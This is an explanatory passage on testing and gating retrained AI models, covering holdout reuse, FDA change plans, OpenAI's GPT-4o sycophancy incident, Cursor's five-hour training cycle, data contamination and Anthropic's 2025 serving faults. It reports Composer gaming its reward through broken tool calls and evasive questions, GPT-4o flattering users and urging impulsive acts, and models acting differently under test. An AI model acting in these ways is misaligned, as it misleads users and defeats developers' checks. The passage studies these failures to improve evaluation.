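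Some recent evidence comes from language models, although it concerns changes to the software around them. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested agents that revise their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the model's weights stay fixed. In each of 30 rounds, an agent proposed a change and a gate decided whether to keep it. The three task sets were HotpotQA and DROP, which contain reading questions, and APPS, which contains programming problems. Gao and colleagues ran each gate on every task set with two models, using 200 examples for the gate's decisions and 300 others to measure the true effect.

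A greedy gate accepted any change with a higher score. On average, 45.59% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on the separate test examples, and the largest drop from an earlier peak averaged almost five points. For TRUST, a gate with an error budget, the figures were 2.78% and 0.05 points.

TRUST limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptable. In the experiments, this limit is 30%. Dividing this error budget evenly over 30 rounds gives the first change a test level of 1%, so TRUST accepts it only if a running measure of the evidence reaches 100. After TRUST accepts one change, the test level for the next doubles to 2% and the required evidence falls to 50, because the same 30% limit allows more errors when more changes are accepted. A language model can move some of the budget toward proposals it rates as promising.

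The greedy gate's errors did less damage to the final result than these error rates suggest. Averaged over the six combinations of task set and model, agents under the greedy gate finished 23.6 points above their starting score, compared with 24.8 under TRUST. The greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six. These agents started with plenty of room to improve, and the good changes outweighed the bad ones. A company that retrains a mature model every week may have few large gains to offset its mistakes.

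Very strict gates did worse. *SGM* (2025) describes a gate that limits the chance of making even one non-improving change in a whole run, and notes that a gate could meet this goal trivially by rejecting everything. Gao and colleagues tested two versions, one of which never accepted a change, while the other accepted three across all its runs. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) also divides one error budget among an unlimited series of changes, giving each later change a smaller share, but does not claim to prove the complete method safe.

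TRUST's guarantee is weaker than its results. The experiments used a margin of ten points, so the 30% limit applies only to changes that lower performance by at least that much. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining from the data how large that correction should be.

### Repeated choices on one held-out set

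Feng, Emerson and Simon's policies avoid reuse by testing candidates only on newly collected patient data. The appliance company scores every candidate on the same 1,000 questions. Each score reflects both the candidate's quality and its luck with those questions, so choosing the highest score favors lucky candidates as well as good ones. If 20 candidates are equally good and any two disagree on 6% of the questions, the best score will be about one percentage point too high on average.

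The same bias can build up from week to week. Suppose the company releases any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, and all of that year's candidates are equally good. The score on the held-out set will rise by about 1.2 points over the year, but the answers customers get will not improve.

The gate's results influence later training too. If a candidate fails on warranty questions, engineers may add warranty examples or change a training setting and try again. Some of these changes will help with warranty questions in general, but others will help only with the ones in the test, even if the engineers never see those questions.

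Total scores alone can reveal a lot about a test's answers. In an extreme example, a developer answers a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin for each one. He does this 100 times and sees only the total score each time. He then keeps the sets of answers that scored above 50%, reverses those that scored below, and takes the majority answer to each question. His combined answers will score about 60% on this test, although he would still average 50% on new questions.

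*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals less about the held-out set by giving the developer only indirect access to it. When the developer asks for a score, Thresholdout compares the results on the training data and the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out result with random noise added and deducts from a budget that limits such replies. It also adds random noise to the threshold, so the type of reply doesn't reveal the exact difference. Once the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

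This method protects the held-out set best when training results are usually reliable. A fine-tuned language model often does much better on examples it has trained on than on new ones, so many requests would use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli et al., 2019) presents a tool that limits how many times a team may use a test set. A developer specifies the condition a new model must meet and how reliable the decision should be. The tool calculates how many examples the test needs and sends an alert when the set has been used too often to judge another model. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes this limit as a budget of reuses, after which the team must refresh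 the set. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) presents a related tool that warns developers when they are overfitting to the test set.

A standard worst-case formula shows why the budget depends on what developers learn from each test. Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance that any model's score is two or more points too high. If the set may have to judge k different models, it needs

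n = ln(k/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) questions.

The company needs about 3,750 test questions for one model and about 8,700 for 52 models chosen in advance. But if developers see whether each model passed before deciding what to train next, each result can lead to either of two candidates. After 52 tests there are about 2⁵² possible candidates, and the company needs about 48,800 questions. Showing developers exact scores would reveal more than a pass or fail, so the company would need even more questions. Renggli and colleagues developed techniques that can reduce the number of questions by up to a factor of 100.

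These calculations allow for a worst-case developer, but most retraining is much less adversarial. Successive versions of a model are also similar, so 52 updates don't provide 52 independent chances to pass by luck. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) found the usual correction too conservative when updates are closely related or mostly beneficial. Their alternative accounts for this similarity, and it approved substantially more good updates while still controlling wrong approvals.

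Evidence from public tests also suggests that the danger is often small in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared results on the public and hidden test data from competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, and found little overfitting from repeated submissions. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) reached a similar conclusion about image recognition. Models scored lower on newly collected images, but those that did best on the old test still tended to do best on the new one. Both studies looked mainly at classification models, many of them tested on far more than 1,000 examples. A company with a small test set and an automated loop has less protection against overfitting.

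The experiments by Gao and colleagues offer a limited check of this for language models. On HotpotQA with one of the two models, 23.33% of the changes that TRUST accepted were not improvements when it made no correction for reused examples. With a correction of 0.03, all of the accepted changes were improvements. However, the correction makes the test stricter overall, so it may have blocked changes that scored well by chance as well as those that overfit the reused examples.

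### The FDA's rules on planned changes

The FDA's 2019 proposal has since become part of US law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can change a device without a new application if the changes follow a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorized. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks.

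The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers updates that software installs automatically as well as those that people approve. It recommends testing a modified device against both the original version and the last modified one. Testing against the original would catch the steady decline that Feng, Emerson and Simon found when comparing updates with the last approved model, and testing against the last modified version would protect improvements made since the original. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes and explain how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data. They should not put an update into use if it fails its tests and they can't resolve the problem.

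The 2022 law also prevents a similar decline from one device to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it originally authorized, before any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than a predecessor that had already become worse through its own changes.

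The guidance leaves the choice of statistical test, margin and sample size to each manufacturer's plan, and its recommendations are not binding. In August 2025 the FDA published another edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the three-part plan. It also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use these plans.

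## What a retrained model can learn that the gate does not test

Fine-tuning changes the weights a model uses for everything it writes, so training examples that improve answers about warranties can also change how long the answers are, how often the assistant apologizes and how readily it passes a customer to a human. The appliance company's gate scores 1,000 answers as right or wrong. If a candidate gets as many right as the incumbent but now flatters every customer, the gate would not detect the flattery, even with 100,000 questions.

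Some real gates are even narrower. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service agent for managing payment cards. To decide whether to accept a new version, its developers had a grader mark only whether each conversation included an unnecessary transfer to human support. An agent that never transferred anyone would get a perfect score, even if it failed to help customers whose cards had been stolen. After release, the developers also tracked a satisfaction survey and the self-service rate. The survey might reveal the problem, but the self-service rate could rise simply because the agent never transferred anyone.

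Retraining on user feedback can make a trait common in a model's answers even if users prefer it only slightly. Suppose 20% of the assistant's answers contain a compliment, and customers give a thumbs-up to 15% of those answers and 10% of the others. If the company trains only on answers with a thumbs-up, 27% of its examples will contain a compliment. If each new model's answers contain compliments as often as its training examples do, the share will reach about 65% after five rounds of retraining and 94% after ten. Most companies mix in other data, which slows the growth, but a correctness score would not detect it.

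Some models also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this limits the alignment results reported there.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

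This was one of a series of updates to GPT-4o. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately and then combines them in a single model. The model first learns to imitate good answers and then goes through reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

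Invented numbers show how two harmless changes can combine badly. Say the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.20 lower than a candid one, and each of two new signals scores it 0.35 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and one new signal has 20%, the flattering answer loses:

0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.35 = −0.09.

If the company adopts both new signals at 20% each, the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, and flattery wins:

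0.6 × (−0.20) + 0.4 × 0.35 = +0.02.

Testing each signal separately would not show this reversal. Only a test of the combined model could, and it would have to measure flattery.

None of OpenAI's release tests for the combined model tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI ran automated offline tests, safety evaluations and a small A/B test, and experienced staff tried the model by hand. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The offline test results, including those for behavior, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

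Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the decision using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidates to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tried these on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

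The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers had found the model's behavior slightly off, but that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well.

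The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. The new reward favored answers that earned them, and the A/B test counted them along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model can do well on all of these measures by flattering people, and a larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as the company had expected. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March. The restoration took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also among the updates that chief executive Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic, but OpenAI would have lost gains in math, science and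 coding by going back further.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts more of the blame on testing, arguing that OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded the tests. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A user who clicks thumbs-up in a chat does both. If Schulman is right, the appliance company could reduce the problem by having its staff rate a sample of conversations, because the assistant isn't flattering them.

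### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. It said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

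OpenAI had a sycophancy measure in use by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. The system card for GPT-5.1 explains that OpenAI uses both kinds of measurement because its offline tests concentrate on long, difficult conversations close to a worst case, while live measurements show how common a problem is and can pick up changes in how people use the model.

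OpenAI has also developed Deployment Simulation, a test that relies less on engineers thinking of the right questions. It uses recent conversations from real users to predict how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, tracked 20 categories of unwanted behavior and looked for new kinds of misaligned behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the predictions with rates after release. In 8 of 11 comparisons involving behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

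The promise to let behavior block a launch is harder for outsiders to check. Two of OpenAI's actions are consistent with it. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short on staying within its authorized scope, and it introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. The commercial incentive remains, however. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Frequent use was also one of the measures that had favored HH.

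Newer models can still be sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy, and GPT-6 Astra, given an ordinary prompt, failed 27.4% of them. Across the models, 94% of the cited failures came after the first reply. A gate made up of single-question tests would miss most failures of this kind.

A prompt instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures to 3.1%. But *FIGS* also includes 110 conversations that test whether a model can offer validation when it is appropriate, and the same instruction raised Astra's failures on these from 0.9% to 15.5%. Across all the models, about half of the new failures were severe. A company that tested only for sycophancy would have recorded a large improvement and missed the harm to users who needed support.

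### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor relies even more directly on users' reactions to retrain its coding model, Composer. Companies usually train coding models on simulated tasks, but Jackson and colleagues note that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Cursor therefore trains on real sessions, in which users typically react to a suggested edit within an hour.

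Each five-hour cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, from sessions with the current version.
2. Software converts users' reactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust the weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, the company deploys the new version and starts collecting data from it.

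The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior. With older data, Cursor would be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the instructions it writes to have Cursor's software read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so a broken call never received a negative reward, and Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Reinforcement learning makes low-scoring responses less likely, so failed attempts became rarer with each update, while nothing reduced the share of broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken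 calls in the data as negative examples.

The other evasion looked more like good behavior. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer could not lose points for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but because of a quirk, the reward kept favoring questions however rare edits became. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

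A measure such as the share of edits that users keep can improve while this happens. Suppose 100 users each ask for an edit, and 80 of the requests are easy and 20 hard. If users keep 95% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones, they keep 84 out of 100. If the model asks questions instead of making edits on 15 of the hard requests, users keep 78 of the remaining 85, or 92%. The share rises by eight points, but users keep six fewer edits. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that its gain arose this way, but a team using this measure should also track how many edits the model attempts.

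Jackson and colleagues do not report whether the versions with these habits passed the test suites. Suites that score finished tasks could catch broken tool calls fairly easily. Evasive clarifying questions would be harder to catch, since a test would have to distinguish them from useful ones.

### Whether real users expose the fault

Both evasions are examples of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking a greater risk but also makes it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done, so each attempted trick becomes a kind of bug report. They acknowledge that this argument assumes the reward captures what users want.

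The GPT-4o update puts that assumption in doubt. Real users in its A/B test preferred the flattering model. Wider use exposed the fault within days, through complaints from vocal users and OpenAI's monitoring, but training on user feedback had already strengthened the behavior.

Cursor has an advantage because a programmer can often see whether code works, while a customer of the appliance company may have no way to judge an answer. If the assistant wrongly tells him that the warranty covers his cracked lid, he will probably give it a thumbs-up, and the company will find out only when he files a claim.

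Conversations in which users become unhappy are still worth reviewing, but they may contain only a small share of the violations. OpenAI used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and these were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its behavior guidelines. If the mood worsens in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, then 200 of the unhappy conversations and 900 of the others contain violations. A team that read only the unhappy conversations would miss 82% of the conversations with violations.

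### When the reward and the gate use the same grader

Using one grader both to reward the model during training and to score it at the gate saves effort, but the gate can then miss bad habits that the model learned from the grader's errors. Suppose the grader tends to give higher marks to answers that cite a help article, even an irrelevant one. Training will teach the candidate to add irrelevant citations, and the gate will give those answers higher scores too. New test questions won't solve this, because the candidate can add such citations to any answer.

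Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A gate that used the training reward would therefore have kept approving new versions after they had started to get worse.

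Meta's twelfth chat model fits the same pattern, because the reward model strongly preferred it but it lowered engagement in the live test. OpenAI took a similar risk with GPT-5 when it turned its sycophancy score into a training reward. It then reported lower sycophancy in offline tests, but the system card does not specify whether the same grader produced the reward and the test scores. Sycophancy also fell in live traffic. That drop is better evidence because it covers a random sample of real answers, but if a similar grader scored those answers, it may have missed the same kinds of flattery.

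A company can use a different grader at the gate and have people score some of the answers. A second grader helps less if it shares the first one's biases, which is likely if both come from the same model family.

### Test questions in the training logs

The held-out set can enter the training data by accident. An engineer might run its 1,000 questions through the live assistant to check that a new server works. The logging software records them as ordinary conversations, and the next training run may include some of them. If staff have corrected the answers, the candidate will learn the corrections. Test questions can also leak if a company draws them from customer traffic without removing those conversations from the training logs.

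Suppose 300 of the 1,000 test questions leak into the training data with their correct answers, and the candidate memorizes them. It answers 87% of all other questions correctly, compared with 90% for the incumbent. The candidate will get about 300 + 609 = 909 right on the test and beat the incumbent's 900, though customers will get worse answers. A single leaked file can cause this, whereas overfitting through repeated choices builds up over many candidates.

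Evidence from public benchmarks suggests that such exposure happens easily. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, a 2024 paper by Balloccu and colleagues, reviewed 255 research papers that used OpenAI's models. It estimated that in the first year, researchers exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks by testing the models under terms that allowed OpenAI to use the data. The study could not establish how many of these examples OpenAI had trained on.

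Removing exact copies may not be enough. In the 2023 paper *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions. Its benchmark scores rivaled those of GPT-4, a much more capable model, and the usual checks for matching text did not catch the rewordings. It is safer for the appliance company to mark every test request when it enters the system and use the mark to exclude it from the logs. Filtering for similar text can be a second check, but many customers ask the same question about returning a kettle, and removing all of those requests would leave a gap in the training data.

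### Training on the system's own answers

An automated loop usually trains each model partly on answers that earlier versions wrote. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odd result of this practice. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The word appeared in metaphors, and no failed test alerted OpenAI to it. The company investigated after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher mentioned the goblins.

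The investigators found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward OpenAI designed for this personality favored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the investigators checked.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, reusing a model's answers as training data can create a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more answers, which then strengthen the habit in the next model. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already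 started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress the habit.

Training on a model's own output can also make subjects disappear, which is harder to notice than goblins. Suppose one customer in 1,000 asks about using an appliance at high altitude, and the company trains on 1,000 answers from the previous model. There is a 37% chance that none of them concerns altitude. If the company uses only its model's own answers from then on, later versions may never recover the subject. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues call this degradation model collapse. They repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on text generated by the previous version and found that its predictions of real text got worse. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the predictions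 worsened much less.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that collapse depends on discarding the original data. In a simple mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's synthetic data replaces the old data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value if the new data is added to the old. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models.

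This makes total collapse unlikely for a company that keeps its human-written data, as Airbnb does when it mixes old examples with new ones. But old examples can become wrong when the right answers change. Those from before the appliance company shortened its return period would teach the model to offer 60 days, so the company has to correct its archive as well as keep it.

Filtering a model's answers before training on them may not keep all of its unwanted habits out of the retrained model. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numerical and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from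 the same underlying model.

An automated loop often meets that condition, because the candidate and the incumbent come from the same model. The experiment was artificial, with training data that came entirely from a model with one strong preference. But it suggests that a company could delete every log containing a known fault and still pass some of the fault on through logs that look harmless.

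### Flat accuracy and shrinking variety

A model can also give a narrower range of answers without getting more of them wrong. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, so a gate that scores answers one at a time will miss the change. The appliance company's model, for example, might send everyone the same general troubleshooting steps, whichever machine they own.

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a recommendation system that began showing highly repetitive content while its standard accuracy measures remained good. Users' sessions became shorter, but confirming the cause took one to two weeks and an audit of content variety. Pandey gives few figures for this case and illustrates it with a simulation.

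The simulation covers five weeks with 100 outputs each. The outputs come from 20 categories in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. Pandey held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 throughout, so the flat accuracy is an assumption. The simulation shows how the proposed measures would respond if variety fell and accuracy did not, but not how often that happens. The paper's limitations section refers to public benchmark datasets, but its description of the experiments shows that the data are synthetic.

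One of Pandey's measures is the number of different categories divided by the number of outputs, which falls from 0.200 to 0.030. The other main measure is entropy, which is highest when outputs are spread evenly across categories. Pandey presents it as an early warning, but it barely moves:

| Week | Categories | Accuracy | Entropy reported by Pandey | Entropy relative to the original 20 categories |
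|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The reported values match a calculation that divides entropy by its maximum for the number of categories still in use. That calculation gives eight evenly used categories the same score as 20. The last column instead divides by the maximum for the original 20, which makes the loss of variety obvious by the third week. A team that monitors entropy should therefore fix the list of categories in advance.

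There is better evidence that training can narrow a language model's output. In the 2023 paper *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only to imitate examples, but gave substantially less varied answers. The less varied models would have scored higher on a gate that measured only performance on new questions. Whether the lost variety matters depends on the task. The appliance company wants every customer to be told the same return period, but it doesn't want the model to give the same repair advice for a kettle and a coffee machine.

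## Staged release and faults outside the model

The appliance company's gate runs 1,000 stored questions through the candidate in a test environment. In production, the same model relies on a prompt, a search index and a pool of servers, and a fault in any of these can cause wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly at the gate. Shadow runs, canary releases and A/B tests check the candidate under conditions closer to everyday use before it serves all customers.

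### Shadow runs

A shadow run is a paired comparison like the one at the gate, but it uses this week's live requests and the search index that customers use. It also lets engineers check how fast the candidate answers under real load, how much it costs to run, and whether the returns software can read its order numbers.

The company has no trusted answers for these requests, so staff still have to grade the models' answers, but pairing them reduces the work. If the company copies 10,000 requests and the two models' answers differ in substance on 800, staff need to grade only those 800 pairs, because matching answers can't contribute to a difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on 6% of the 10,000 requests, the comparison can detect a loss in accuracy of about 0.6 percentage points with 80% power.

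Some changes can be detected without grading answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for safer deployment of language-model systems, proposes measuring how often two versions choose different types of outcome for the same request. These types include answering, abstaining, passing the request to a human and authorizing an action. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each transfer 50 of 1,000 customers to staff, but 20 of the candidate's 50 are different customers. Both versions have a transfer rate of 5%, yet the outcome has changed for 40 people. *RADE* applies the measure to a fixed set of test requests, but it would also work on copies of live requests. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests worth reading. It also misses a wrong warranty period if both versions answered the question.

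A shadow run can't show how customers respond to the candidate, because they see only the incumbent's answers. This limits the test from the customer's second message on. If a customer asks about returning a kettle, the incumbent might ask when she bought it. Her reply, "in March", won't fit the candidate's conversation if the candidate answered her first message directly. Engineers can instead give the candidate the conversation with the incumbent's replies and ask for the next message, but then they won't see mistakes that build up over the candidate's own replies. The company also has to prevent the candidate from taking actions such as issuing refunds, because a customer might otherwise receive two.

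### Canary releases

A canary release limits the damage a faulty candidate can do by serving it to only a few real customers. Suppose a fault makes one answer in ten wrong and engineers notice after a day. With 2% of traffic on the candidate, about 29 customers will have received a wrong answer, compared with about 1,430 under a full release.

The company compares the canary group with everyone else on measures such as complaints, transfers to staff and error messages, and increases the canary's share of traffic in steps if nothing looks wrong. If customers normally give a thumbs-down to 4% of conversations, a week of canary traffic (2,000 conversations) gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 1.1 percentage points. But engineers rarely wait a week before looking. If they test the results every day at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm during the week is about 15%, so they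 need a stricter threshold for each test.

Even a large canary group won't reveal every fault. Some faults appear only when the new version carries the full load. Others lie in equipment that the canary and control groups share, so both get worse and the difference between them stays near zero. If the canary group consists of employees or volunteers, they may also use the assistant differently from ordinary customers.

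### A/B tests

A canary group may be a single region or data center, where customers might have complained more anyway. The groups in an A/B test are chosen randomly, so they differ only by chance and in the version they use. If each group received 10% of traffic for a week, as in Meta's tests, the appliance company would have 10,000 conversations per group and could detect a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the thumbs-down rate. It should keep each customer on one version, because the effects of the two versions can't be separated for someone who switches between them.

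A short test can't show harm that takes weeks to appear. If the candidate model tells customers they have 60 days to return a kettle when they have 30, the customers will be satisfied during the test and angry six weeks later. A longer test would show this, but a company that retrains weekly would have replaced the candidate several times by then. It could keep a small group of customers on an old version for months, but their answers would be outdated. A longer A/B test of OpenAI's GPT-4o update would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because users liked the flattery that made the update harmful.

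### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chips and sells access to the models directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in this equipment and its software made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year.

The first fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to a model called Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. These were configured for an upcoming version that could take in far more text at once, with a context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share of Sonnet 4 requests sent there peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

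Misrouting affected users unevenly. Routing was "sticky", so a server that wrongly handled one request was likely to handle the follow-up requests too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

On August 25, Anthropic caused a second fault by misconfiguring some servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, Claude occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or made obvious syntax errors in code. The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token. Engineers had removed an older workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it, but the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. With certain model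 configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the bug could exclude the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic ordinarily checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and small canary groups. These evaluations did not detect the drop in quality that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding test that scores only the finished program would miss an error the model made and then corrected. Anthropic also admits relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

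User reports contained evidence of the three faults, but it was hard to interpret. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When negative reports jumped on August 29, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Privacy rules slowed them further by limiting when they could read users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

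### Why a canary can miss a severe fault

Anthropic didn't publish how often misrouted requests failed, so the rates here are invented. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers fail, and 50% fail when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises by

0.008 × (50% − 5%) = 0.36 percentage points,

from 5% to 5.36%. The power formula from the promotion gate gives the number of conversations the company would have to grade in each of two separate groups, one affected and one not:

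n = 2.487² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.0536 × 0.9464) / 0.0036² ≈ 47,000.

The appliance company's canary would take more than 23 weeks to collect that many conversations. Its staff, who check 500 a week, would take almost two years to grade just one group. Sticky routing increases the number of conversations needed because one customer's conversations tend to fail together. If staff grade five conversations per customer and the correlation between a customer's failures is 0.2, they need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many, or about 84,000.

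The total falls sharply when engineers look at the right part of the traffic:

| What the company compares with normal traffic | Failure rate, up from 5% | Graded conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 5.36% | 47,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 12.2% | 185 |
| Requests on the long-context servers, 10% misrouted | 9.5% | 410 |
| Short requests on the long-context servers | 50% | about 10 |

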